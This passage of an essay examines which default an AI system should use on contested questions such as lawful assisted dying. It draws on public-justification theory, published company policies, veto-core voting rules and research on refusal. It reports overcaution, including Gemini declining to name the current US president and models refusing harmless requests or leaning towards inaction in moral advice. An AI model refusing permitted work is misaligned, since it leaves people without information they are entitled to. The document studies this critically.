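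Using the starting state as a baseline is like using the previous model's behaviour, since both treat later changes as suspect, even improvements. Inaction is more like refusal, or like having no system. The research shows that a default can produce bad results even when it sounds neutral, but it doesn't show which default is fair. Engineers could reject a baseline that led an agent to steal someone's lunch because everybody could recognise that as a failure. People who disagree about assisted dying have no comparable standard, because they disagree about which responses are failures.

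Inaction is also easier to define for some machines than for others. A robot arm can stay still, but a self-driving car that does nothing on a bend will leave the road. A conversational model can return an empty reply, but getting no answer may affect what the user does next.

### Questions about lawful assisted dying

Suppose assisted dying is lawful for terminally ill adults, and a public hospital is considering an AI system that would answer patients' questions on all kinds of subjects. There are five options for questions about assisted dying:

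- R: the system refuses to discuss it.
- S: the system states the relevant facts and refers the patient to a doctor.
- F: the system discusses the subject fully, including arguments for and against.
- U: the system has no rule on the topic and responds as its general training leads it to.
- N: the hospital has no such system.

Three people represent the public. The objector believes assisted dying is wrong, the advocate campaigns for patients' choices, and the clinician cares most about accurate information and contact with staff. The table lists their rankings from best to worst.

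| Rank | Objector | Patient advocate | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | F | S |
| 2 | S | U | F |
| 3 | N | S | N |
| 4 | F | R | R |
| 5 | U | N | U |

A person could hold any of these rankings without making an obvious mistake. The objector prefers F to U because a rule for full discussion would at least ensure that patients hear the case against assisted dying. The advocate expects a system without a rule to discuss most of what patients ask about, so she prefers it to a brief statement and a referral. She ranks N last because the system helps patients with many other things. The clinician thinks that a refusal may discourage patients from raising the subject with anyone, but that without a system they would ask the staff.

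The eligible set changes with the baseline:

| Baseline | Options that everyone ranks above it | Whose first choice results |
|---|---|---|
| R, refusal | None, so refusal stands | Objector |
| U, no rule on the topic | F | Patient advocate |
| N, no system | S | Clinician |

Each baseline gives a different person her first choice, although nobody's opinions have changed. With R as the baseline, the objector prefers nothing else and can block every change. With U, the advocate accepts only F, and the other two also accept it because they like U least. With N, the objector rules out F and the clinician rules out R, which leaves S. If the hospital uses the previous model's behaviour as its baseline and that model gave facts and a referral, S stands because the clinician likes it best and can block any change. If that model had discussed the subject fully, F would be permanent because the advocate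 likes it best.

The anarchy objection can arise here too. Suppose a good telephone service opens, and the advocate would now rather have no hospital system than one that gives only facts and a referral. Her ranking becomes F, U, N, S, R. With N as the baseline, she accepts F and U, the objector accepts R and S, and no option is acceptable to both. The hospital would have to do without the whole system because patients had gained a better service elsewhere and the two sides disagreed about one topic.

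It could avoid this by withdrawing the system only from questions about assisted dying, but a system that is unavailable on one subject is hard to distinguish from one that refuses to discuss it. N is a separate option only if people judge the rule on assisted dying together with everything else the system does. Lister found the same problem in grouping laws. People who depend on the system for other help have little power over the rule if the system is judged as a package, but if the topic is judged separately, the baseline becomes refusal and the objector gets his way.

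Another difficulty with using U as the baseline is that the developer can change what U involves. Suppose training the model to be very cautious about suicide makes it treat every question about assisted dying as an emergency. The objector might now rank U second, just below refusal. The advocate and the clinician might prefer a refusal to U, because a refusal would not treat a dying patient's lawful question as a crisis. The rankings could then be R, U, S, N, F for the objector and F, S, R, U, N for the advocate, with the clinician's unchanged. Only R is now above U in all three rankings, so the baseline that previously justified full discussion now justifies refusal. The developer could bring this about without writing a rule on assisted dying or consulting any of the three.

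## Whether refusal and silence are neutral, 2023 to 2026

Developers have to give their models some default for contested questions, whether or not they owe anyone a public justification for it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have published long accounts of how they want their models to behave, and both deny that refusing is automatically the safe choice. Researchers have measured how often models refuse harmless requests and whether their moral advice tends to favour inaction.

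### Anthropic on the costs of refusing

Anthropic released *Claude’s Constitution* in January 2026 and uses it both to train Claude and to tell the public what the company is aiming for. The company writes that being unhelpful is "never trivially" safe, and that excessive caution is as real a risk as harm or dishonesty. Refusing can do direct harm, for example by leaving a person without useful information or a business with its work undone. Needless refusals also hurt Anthropic indirectly by damaging its reputation and weakening its case that an AI system can be both safe and helpful.

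Anthropic sells answers, so it has a commercial reason to count refusals as harmful, and its opinion is not strong evidence that they are. But the direct harm doesn't depend on Anthropic's interests. A patient who is refused information they need goes without it whether or not the company loses a customer.

Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 people sending the same message, such as a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. Most of them are probably curious or want to stay safe, and a few may want to hurt someone. Claude can't tell them apart, so Anthropic describes Claude's choice of response as more like a policy than an individual decision. Refusing would withhold a safety warning from most senders and barely hinder those who want to cause harm, since they could easily find the information online. For a sufficiently dangerous request, however, Anthropic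 wants Claude to refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

This method adds up gains and losses, so it doesn't give anybody a veto. It also shows why a refusal is a rule like any other, since a refusal applies to everyone who sends the message, including people who have reasons nobody would object to.

Refusal has a special status in one part of Anthropic's scheme. The company lists a few hard constraints, things Claude must never do, such as giving serious help to someone who wants to build a weapon capable of mass casualties. The constraints forbid actions but do not require Claude to prevent other people from doing the same things. Claude can therefore satisfy all of them at once by refusing, which Anthropic calls "the null action". The company accepts the unattractive consequence that Claude should not undermine legitimate human oversight even to stop someone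 else's bioweapons attack.

Gaus's presumption in favour of liberty has the same structure, but Anthropic defends that structure differently, by appealing to the value of predictable behaviour when mistakes could be catastrophic. It doesn't claim that a refusal wrongs nobody, and it says that a refusal can conflict with its other aims for Claude even when no hard constraint is broken.

A milder preference for restriction appears elsewhere. When a user's message contains unverified text attributed to the business running the service, Anthropic wants Claude to be wary if the text would loosen its behaviour, but Claude can simply follow a request for more caution, such as a ban on swearing. Businesses may also restrict the subjects Claude discusses without giving a reason. For example, an airline can tell it not to discuss the weather, perhaps so that customers don't take its remarks as a forecast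 of delays.

Anthropic limits what such restrictions can do to users. By default, Claude should always be willing to tell people what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, and should give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. If it helps with only part of a task, it should say so rather than pass off a weaker answer as its best. These rules make an open refusal less harmful than a hidden one, at least for people who can find help elsewhere.

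Doing nothing is also harder to define once a model carries out long tasks. Anthropic compares Claude to a surgeon with doubts about an operation, who should decline to perform it rather than stop partway through. An agent that has moved half a company's records to a new system can do more damage by stopping than by finishing.

### What the companies want on political questions

Neither company defaults to silence on politics. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. Claude should give balanced information, use neutral terms where it can, and make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. But it should generally keep its own opinions on subjects such as abortion to itself, as many professionals do with the public. Claude may decline to share an opinion, but it should not be deliberately vague about the facts or arguments to avoid controversy, which Anthropic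 calls "epistemic cowardice".

OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, which it revises several times a year. Reason's *OpenAI* (2025), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the February 2025 edition, in which OpenAI committed itself to "intellectual freedom" and said that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion. In one example, a user asks for American SAT scores by ethnicity and parents' education. OpenAI says that giving the figures complies with its rules and that refusing with "Sorry, I can't assist with that" violates them.

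The post also notes that the rules are not entirely neutral between viewpoints. For instance, they forbid the model to praise violent extremist agendas, though it may discuss them critically or factually. In another example, a user asks whether it is all right to celebrate Independence Day. The answer OpenAI approves begins "Absolutely!" and describes the holiday as a meaningful way to honour history. Many Americans would find this harmless, and a refusal would have been absurd, but somebody who associates the date with slavery or the seizure of native land could reasonably think the answer takes a side.

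OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new edition on 29 October 2026. Its five core values include minimising harm and supporting people's ability to make their own choices. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style but kept the requirement to approach questions objectively. Users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of a user who has told ChatGPT that he is a committed Democrat. If he asks about a Supreme Court ruling, he should still get both sides' arguments unless he asks for a partisan account.

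Here "default" means a setting that each user can change for himself. This works like Gaus's jurisdictional rights, because a Democrat and a Republican can each ask for the slant they prefer without having to accept the other's choice. It does little for people who object to what others read. Somebody who thinks partisan answers are bad for democracy still has to live among voters who ask for them.

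OpenAI also tries to keep the model from overriding users for their own good. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the new edition's warning that a model undermines a person's agency if it privately decides what they "really" want. On his reading, the model should warn people about a bad decision but let them make it. He thinks the new edition is close to the old one in substance, and complains that many of its examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. This is a serious gap for contested questions, because the difficult cases are the ones where people disagree about whether an answer does harm.

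Both companies' documents describe how they intend their models to behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully reflect the new edition, and Anthropic acknowledges something similar about Claude. The documents also leave out most of what a convergence theorist would ask for. Anthropic concedes that its approach to ethics is "not fully neutral" across philosophical positions, and it aims for judgments that large groups of the people affected can be reasonably comfortable with. Ruth, the Seventh-day Adventist, could be outside every such group and have no way to block a rule.

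### Measuring political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that uses about 500 prompts with different political slants, covering 100 topics. OpenAI scores the responses on five kinds of bias, including political refusal, in which the model declines without a good reason to discuss a political question.

OpenAI found that its models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. The bias usually appeared as personal opinions, one-sided coverage, or language that inflamed the user's own. Its GPT-5 models scored 30% lower on bias than their predecessors. The company applied the same method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias.

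The 0.01% figure is less reassuring than it looks because it is a share of all responses, including answers to requests for recipes or code, which mostly give the model no occasion for political bias. If one response in a hundred were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. OpenAI also designed the test, defined objectivity and scored its own models, mainly on American English prompts. It took early results to suggest that the same kinds of bias occur elsewhere, but that doesn't show they occur equally often in every language.

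OpenAI wrote in an earlier statement, *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025), that too much caution can limit exploration and too much opinion can feel like overreach. It had held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum. Such sessions can show that one group sees a refusal as censorship, or that another sees an answer as propaganda. They can't determine how much weight each complaint deserves, which is what people with different baselines disagree about.

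### Google's silence on elections

By contrast, before the 2024 elections Google restricted which election questions its chatbot, now called Gemini, would answer, and it presented this as a precaution. Gemini responded to restricted questions with a message that it couldn't help and a suggestion to try Google Search.

*Google still limits how Gemini answers political questions* (TechCrunch, 2025) reported that the restrictions remained in place in March 2025, after many of those elections were over. In TechCrunch's tests, Gemini sometimes declined to name the current American president and vice-president. In one exchange it called Donald Trump the "former president" and then declined to answer a follow-up question. Google attributed the error to Trump's non-consecutive terms and said it was working on a correction.

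Google's rule treated the candidates alike, because Gemini declined to discuss any of them, but this can affect candidates unequally. A well-known incumbent loses little when voters can't ask about either candidate, while a newcomer may lose a chance to become known. The rule didn't prevent an error about a political figure, and it made the error harder for the user to correct. The search engine that Gemini recommended is Google's own product.

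One outlet ran these tests, so they show that the refusals happened but not how common they were or whether they changed how anyone voted. Google could fairly reply that a wrong answer about a polling station may keep someone from voting, and that a search engine at least shows where its information comes from. That is a good reason to prefer refusal on some subjects, but it doesn't make refusal neutral, because it depends on comparing likely harms.

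### Refusal as an approximation of neutrality

Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no AI system can be completely neutral in politics. People disagree about what neutrality is, and bias can enter through the training data, the system's design and the way people use it. Fisher and colleagues borrow from Joseph Raz, the critic of public justification, the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and conclude that developers should try to approximate it.

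They propose eight techniques, each of which applies to a single response, a whole system or the range of systems people can choose from. The techniques for single responses include refusing, answering without taking a position, presenting several reasonable views, and telling the user that an answer leans one way. Refusing is simple and avoids stating a partisan view, but the person who asked learns nothing about the subject.

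It is more accurate to treat refusal as one approximation of neutrality among several than as the absence of a position. How closely it approximates neutrality depends on the pattern of refusals. A model that declined to praise one party but agreed to praise its rival would be biased even if each refusal looked cautious. Refusing every political request would avoid this kind of bias, but it would still favour people who don't want such questions answered.

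To present several reasonable views, a developer has to decide which views are reasonable. Public reason liberals face the same problem when they decide whose objections count. Fisher and colleagues can avoid part of this problem because they don't claim that any technique would be acceptable to everyone. Their argument supports comparing techniques by their effects, but it leaves open whether usefulness should outweigh the risk of influencing people.

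### Judging the answer instead of the request

For several years, developers made models safe mainly by training them to refuse unsafe requests. The model had to judge from the request whether the user meant harm, and then answer or decline. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, August 2025) described a replacement, in which the model has to produce the most helpful response that is still safe, whatever the user's intention.

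A worried tenant and a burglar could both ask how burglars open a common type of door lock. A model that judges the request has to guess which of them is asking. If it instead judges its own answer, it can explain that the lock is weak and recommend a better one without giving the steps for opening it, so the tenant gets most of what she needs and the burglar gets little.

In training, the model first learns from examples to reason about written safety policies. It then tries out responses in reinforcement learning, which penalizes unsafe ones according to their severity and rewards helpful ones, even if they help only indirectly by pointing to a safer alternative. A bare refusal therefore avoids the penalty but misses the reward that a better response could earn.

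The researchers compared the two kinds of training in controlled experiments, and compared GPT-5, which used the new method, with OpenAI's earlier model o3. They report that the new method made responses safer on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, made the remaining failures less severe, and substantially increased helpfulness. Human and automated judges preferred its results. The GPT-5 comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments, because the two models differ in much more than their safety training. OpenAI was also assessing its own method against its own policies.

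If the results hold, they undermine one common defence of refusal, that a model can become safer only by becoming less useful. For many requests, a refusal was worse than a partial answer, and people with different values could agree on that. The method helps less when people disagree about what makes an answer unsafe. Someone opposed to assisted dying may think a balanced discussion of it is itself harmful, and anyone designing a reward for safe answers has to decide whether he is right.

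Researchers have since tried to improve the refusals that remain. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives, partly because models trained mainly to refuse can learn a superficial habit that is easy to bypass. One earlier method steers the model's internal activity towards safe content in place of a refusal. *ALTSTEER* instead keeps the refusal but steers the response to explain the decision and suggest something constructive the user can do next.

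### How often models refuse harmless requests

The tests for over-refusal began with requests that sound dangerous but aren't. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023) has 250 such prompts, including one that asks how to kill a Python process, meaning stop a computer program. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Some models at the time refused many of the safe prompts, apparently because of words such as "kill".

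Handwritten tests are small, and developers can train their models on them. *OR-Bench* (Cui and colleagues, 2024) instead used language models to generate about 80,000 prompts that seem harmful, and other models to check that answering them would be acceptable. Models that rejected more of the truly harmful prompts also tended to reject more of the harmless ones. This suggests a trade-off, but the models tested predate the change to judging answers, which was meant to weaken that trade-off.

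Refusal rates have fallen on some newer tests. In its 2025 documentation for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic reported refusals on well under 1% of the harmless requests it tried. This figure is not comparable with results from *XSTest* or *OR-Bench*, which use prompts chosen because they were likely to confuse a model. A low average can also hide a much higher rate on a few subjects. A model that answers a thousand ordinary requests but declines every question about abortion can still have a low overall refusal rate.

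Every such test needs somebody to decide which requests are harmless. That is easy for the Python process, but if a model refused a question about the arguments for assisted dying, the objector would label the refusal correct and the patient advocate would label it an error. Over-refusal tests therefore work best where people already agree about the right response, and a low score can't show that a model's refusals on contested subjects are justified.

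Refusals may also affect some users more than others. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, gave GPT-3.5 invented user biographies followed by identical requests. The model refused requests for censored or illegal information more often when the user appeared to be younger, female or Asian American. It was also more likely to refuse to argue for a political position the user would probably disagree with. The American football team a user supported could also affect whether the model refused.

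GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and the biographies were artificial, so these findings are little evidence of how current models treat people. They do show that a conservative who wanted to understand the case for a liberal policy could have more trouble getting it than a liberal who sent the same request, a difference that average rates miss. OpenAI's rule against inferring a political slant from what it knows about a user addresses a related problem, but publishing a rule doesn't show whether the models follow it.

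### A preference for inaction in moral advice

A model can also favour inaction without refusing, by advising people to leave things as they are. Omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful failure to act. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested for it in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*.

They began with 22 dilemmas and compared the answers of several models with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set a person's own interest against the good of a group. When the benefits of an action conflicted with a moral rule it would break, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more strongly than the people did.

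A model might appear to favour inaction because it tends to answer "no". If a woman asks whether she should report a colleague for false expense claims, "no" means doing nothing, but if she asks whether she should keep quiet, "no" means reporting him. Asking the question both ways can separate the two tendencies. A second study with 474 people found both in the models. Most models leaned towards "no", so they could reverse their advice when the question was reworded, while the people showed no such lean.

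A third study, with 491 people, found the same biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. The researchers compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably caused the biases. If so, a model with no rule on some subject may still lean towards inaction without anyone intending it.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. The results also can't be used to predict how often a model would refuse, because they concern advice to users, and a model that advises someone not to act has still answered her question.

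The comparison with people doesn't show which of them is right either. People also have an omission bias, so matching their average would only give the model a weaker version of it. Whether it is a bias at all depends on a moral question. A defender of the presumption in favour of liberty may think some preference for inaction is correct, while someone who holds people equally responsible for the harm they cause and the harm they allow will think it is a mistake. The lean towards "no" is different, because no plausible moral view makes it right to report a colleague only if the question is phrased one way. Both could therefore ask a developer to remove that lean without first agreeing on a baseline.

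## Rules for AI without a single veto or a fixed default

In the hospital example, each baseline gave one person their first choice because a single objection could keep the hospital from changing that baseline. The hospital could limit each group's veto to match its size, ask people to set aside reasons that others don't share, or let each patient choose how the system treats the subject. Each option makes it easier to reach a rule but takes away something that convergence theorists wanted to protect.

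### Vetoes in proportion to numbers

In 1978 the economist Dennis Mueller proposed a way of voting that gives everyone a veto without protecting the status quo. As Ianovski and Kondratev (2020) explain in *Computing the proportional veto core*, each voter proposes one option, and the status quo is added to the list. The voters then take turns striking off the option they like least. Because there is one more option than voters, one survives, and it is nobody's last choice. But the result can depend on who goes first, and the method works only with exactly one more option than voters.

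Another economist, Hervé Moulin, removed both restrictions in 1981 by giving vetoes to groups. If there are *m* options and *n* people, a group of *t* people can veto this many options:

*v*(*t*) = ⌈*mt*/*n*⌉ − 1

The brackets mean that *mt*/*n* is rounded up to a whole number. A group can block an option if all its members prefer some set of other options to it and they have enough vetoes to strike off everything outside that set. The options that no group can block form the proportional veto core. Even the whole public can veto only *m* − 1 options, and Moulin proved that the core always contains at least one option. The anarchy objection therefore can't arise in its strict form.

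Suppose the objector, the patient advocate and the clinician each represent a third of the public. The five options are refusal (R), facts with a referral (S), full discussion (F), no rule on the topic (U) and no system (N). One group has ⌈5/3⌉ − 1 = 1 veto, and two groups together have ⌈10/3⌉ − 1 = 3. One group can therefore block only its last choice. Two groups together can block any option if they both prefer the same two other options to it.

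| Option | Who can block it | What they all prefer to it |
|---|---|---|
| R | Advocates and clinicians together | S and F |
| S | Nobody | |
| F | Nobody | |
| U | Objectors alone, or clinicians alone | Everything else |
| N | Advocates alone | Everything else |

The core is {S, F}. It excludes refusal, even though that is the objectors' first choice. Nobody has to name a default, because "no rule" and "no system" are ordinary options on the list. The hospital still needs a way to choose between S and F. S would win a majority vote, since both the objectors and the clinicians prefer it.

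The objectors would rather have no system than full discussion, but their one veto isn't enough to block F. A smaller group would have no veto, because blocking one option out of five takes more than a fifth of the public. Ruth could defeat the Sunday law alone on a convergence view, but here she could block an option only if the town had more options than people. *k-Approval Veto* (2025) describes the core as the best possible protection of minorities from their worst outcomes, but the core protects only minorities above a certain size.

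Adding voters can also increase the number of options that remain, whereas in Gaus's model adding people to the public could only remove laws from the eligible set. In an example from Ianovski and Kondratev with five options, the core contains only one option when there are four voters. When a fifth voter joins, no voter can block an option alone, and the core contains four options.

A convergence theorist couldn't accept membership of the core as public justification, because F is in the core even though a third of the public has what she would count as a defeater for it, at least if the baseline is having no system. She could still use the core to choose from the eligible set. Gaus held that a procedure for making that choice only has to be reasonable, and the core may well meet that standard. But she would need a baseline to find the eligible set.

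### Who writes the list

The core has no default, but it depends on which options are listed. Suppose the hospital adds slight variants of existing options, such as a reworded refusal, and everyone ranks each variant just below the original.

| Options on the list | Core |
|---|---|
| The original five | S and F |
| The five and a second version of R | R, S and F |
| The five and two more versions of S | S |

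In the second row, the advocates and clinicians have three vetoes for six options but would need four to block refusal. In the third row, each group has two vetoes, so the objectors can block F as well as U. Whoever writes the list could therefore keep refusal from being blocked, or get full discussion blocked, without changing anyone's mind.

One remedy is to give options unequal weights. *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) defines a broader family of cores with weights on voters and options. Moulin's core is the case where all the weights are equal. If the two versions of refusal shared the weight of one option, the advocates and clinicians could block both again. But someone would have to decide which options are versions of the same one. The objector might say that F and U are one option, since both let the system discuss assisted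 dying at length.

The list of options is a larger problem for AI because a model could respond in endless ways. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) consider an AI agent that serves people with different goals. A policy specifies how the agent acts in every situation. Because there are infinitely many policies, they measure shares of the policy space by volume. A group with 30% of the people can veto about 30% of the space. Their method finds a policy in the core by having each person in turn remove the part of the space they like least. The agent then follows the remaining policy with the highest total reward.

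Choosing the policy with the highest total reward would be easier, but Alamdari and colleagues point out that doubling one person's reward numbers could change the result even though her preferences stay the same. Vetoes avoid this because they depend only on how people rank policies. The paper's experiments compare other voting rules, so they don't show how well the veto core works in practice.

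### Trials with AI-written statements and responses

Developers who consult the public have tended to rely on majorities. Anthropic once drew up a constitution for its model from principles that members of the public had voted on, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process left minority views aside. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar objection to the Habermas machine, an AI tool that drafts statements for a divided group and chooses among them by a majoritarian voting rule. If it drafted 99 neutral statements and one that insulted a minority, a slight majority could choose the insulting one, whereas the veto core would let even a small minority block it.

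To test this, Chooi and colleagues had a language model play 100 people with invented biographies and write a statement for each person on each of six political topics. They then used several voting rules to choose a statement, based on only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements. They scored each choice by how large a share of the public they would have to subtract from every group's size before no group could block the statement, so lower is better. On abortion, a rule that picks from the veto core averaged 0.08%, and the Habermas machine's rule averaged 1.1%. Choosing the statement with the most first preferences averaged 8.7%, worse than picking at random (6.1%).

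The core rule was bound to do well on a measure derived from the core, and the voters were simulated. It is more useful for a developer to know that when a model was given only the topic of abortion and wrote its own compromise, the result was much less acceptable to conservatives than to the mixed public. The compromise scored about 1% with the mixed public and 28% with a public of conservatives, where a random statement scored 18% (lower is better).

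The veto core needs a source of options, and a model is the obvious one. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that people must find this source broadly acceptable. They suggest that a base model, which has not yet been trained as an assistant, may be neutral enough, or that the options could come from the views of randomly chosen members of the public. But developers also choose the text a base model is trained on, so the first suggestion relies on a disputed default. Drawing options from the public is easier to defend, but common views would then supply more of the options, and rare ones may supply none.

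Another difficulty is that some option always passes, even if every option on the list is bad. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) give an example in which almost everyone accepts almost every option, yet the only option in Moulin's core is one that nobody accepts. They therefore ask people which options they find acceptable as well as how they rank them, and don't let anyone help block an option they accept.

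Suppose each group in the hospital accepts only what it ranks above having no system. The advocates then accept refusal and can't help block it, so R joins S and F in the core. Dong and colleagues prefer another version, in which a group's power depends on its size relative to the number of people who accept the option. Two thirds of the public accept full discussion, so it has half as many objectors as supporters, which is enough to block it. The clinicians can block refusal in the same way, leaving only S in the core. Gaus's test gives the same result when the baseline is having no system, as expected, because each group used that baseline to decide what was acceptable.

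People could draw this line elsewhere, and the more options someone finds unacceptable, the more they can help to block. Arneson's complaint about the pickiest people therefore applies here too, although a small group's influence remains limited. In the version that Dong and colleagues prefer, every option needs the support of at least half the public, so it is also possible that none will pass.

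They tested these rules on real people's rankings of four AI responses to each of 319 ethical prompts. On 50 prompts, accepting every response that a majority approved let through at least one that a minority should have been able to block. On 52 prompts, the first version of their core let through a response that fewer than half of the people approved. Their preferred version avoided both failures on every prompt, as its definition guarantees.

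The same data give a rare indication of how often letting any one person veto a response would leave none. On 175 of the 319 prompts, at least one response was acceptable to everyone who judged it. On the other 144, or 45%, each of the four responses was unacceptable to at least one person. These people gave their own opinions without any idealisation, and a developer could have written a fifth response that they all accepted. Still, unanimity about a model's answers seems achievable, though a developer can't count on it.

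### Leaving out reasons that others don't share

Under Lister's reasons-for-decisions frame, the hospital would exclude any reason for a rule that people can reasonably reject. This suits an AI system because refusing and answering are both decisions, and each needs a shared reason. The hospital couldn't have the system refuse on religious grounds and then defend the refusal as doing nothing.

The objector may believe that only God may end a life, and the advocate may believe that the best life is one a person controls to its end. Other people can reasonably reject both beliefs, so neither counts as a reason for choosing a rule. Everyone can recognise the value of accurate information, the danger that a depressed patient will feel pressure to die, and the need for patients to understand their lawful options. A hospital could choose F if it gives most weight to patients' understanding, R if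 it gives most weight to the danger of pressure, or S if it tries to address both. It could also choose N because the system costs too much.

The frame rules out very few options, but it does rule out certain grounds for choosing them. A board would violate it by choosing refusal because assisted dying is a sin, but not by choosing refusal in order to protect depressed patients, even though patients would see the same message in both cases. The frame can also permit a rule that protects patients from their own choices, because Lister treats paternalism as a separate issue from public justification.

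Exclusion may also burden one side more than the other. Lister expected it to rule out some strongly egalitarian views about the economy and some highly inegalitarian ones. In the hospital, the advocate can restate most of her case in terms of information and lawful choice. If the objector's case rests mainly on the sanctity of life, he has much less left to say once he sets that belief aside.

Developers also face a practical problem because much of their training data records what people prefer but not why. Bell and colleagues describe a user who typed a sentence of nonsense words and received two polite requests for clarification. The person comparing them preferred the more detailed one because the other seemed dismissive, not because of its detail. Similarly, someone might give an answer about assisted dying a low rating because it was inaccurate or because he thinks the subject is sinful.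 A developer who trains a model on the rating alone can't exclude the second reason.

Bell and colleagues collect written reasons and use a language model to turn them into general principles, which a developer could at least inspect. But their method keeps the principles that best predict people's preferences or are most typical of people's stated values, and a typical principle may still rest on a reason that some people reasonably reject.

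A consensus theorist could call the result public justification, but a convergence theorist could not, because the hospital could adopt F even if the objector's religious conviction gave him a defeater. If he had no defeater, the hospital wouldn't need to exclude his reasons.

### Letting each user choose

Gaus thought that people who disagree about how to use land can live together if each has his own field. A hospital could apply this idea by letting each patient choose whether its AI refuses to discuss assisted dying, gives facts and a referral, or discusses it fully. A patient who shares the objector's faith would never have to read about assisted dying, and the advocate could discuss it at length.

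Letting each user choose the settings works well for the tone or language of a reply, which matters mostly to the person reading it, but less well when other people have a stake in the answer. The man who fears for his sick mother gains nothing from changing his own settings. The problem is worse with dangerous information, because someone who wants to build a weapon would switch off the restriction. A society that gives each user a sphere of choice still needs common rules about what that sphere includes.

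One of those rules determines which settings are available, and *Generative Social Choice* (2025) offers a way to draw up the list. Most earlier tools looked for one statement that everyone could endorse. This method produces several statements that may conflict, each representing a different part of the public, and a hospital could base its settings on them. But because the method aims to represent groups in proportion to their size, a minority as small as Ruth's might find no setting that suited it.

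Patients' choice is then a sixth option, and the objector has to compare it with the other five. If he mainly wants to keep the subject out of his own conversations, he may prefer patients' choice to having no system. If he thinks these discussions lead other people to end their lives, he may consider it almost as bad as F and try to defeat it. Developers could find out which objection people have by asking separately what they want for themselves and what they want for everyone. Bell and colleagues asked both questions about two sets of principles, and people preferred the same set for personal and for widespread use, but this doesn't show how often the answers would differ on a subject like assisted dying.

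The system also needs a default setting for patients who haven't chosen one. Defaulting to refusal favours the objector, while defaulting to full discussion favours the advocate. The hospital could ask every patient to choose, but it would then have to raise assisted dying with someone who came in with a broken wrist, and patients who skipped the question would still need a default. Patients who are confused or in despair may be unable to choose well, and the objector worries about them most.

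The choice of default still matters less when patients can change it, provided the system tells them they can. A patient who knows about the setting can get a full discussion in a few seconds, whereas a fixed refusal would send her elsewhere.

A convergence theorist could accept this arrangement as publicly justified more readily than the other two, because it leaves each patient free to act on reasons that nobody else shares. She would still have to show that everyone prefers it to the baseline. They plausibly do when the choice is between formal and friendly replies. For assisted dying, she would have to show that the objector has sufficient reason to treat another patient's conversation as that patient's own business, and he may object because he thinks it is not.
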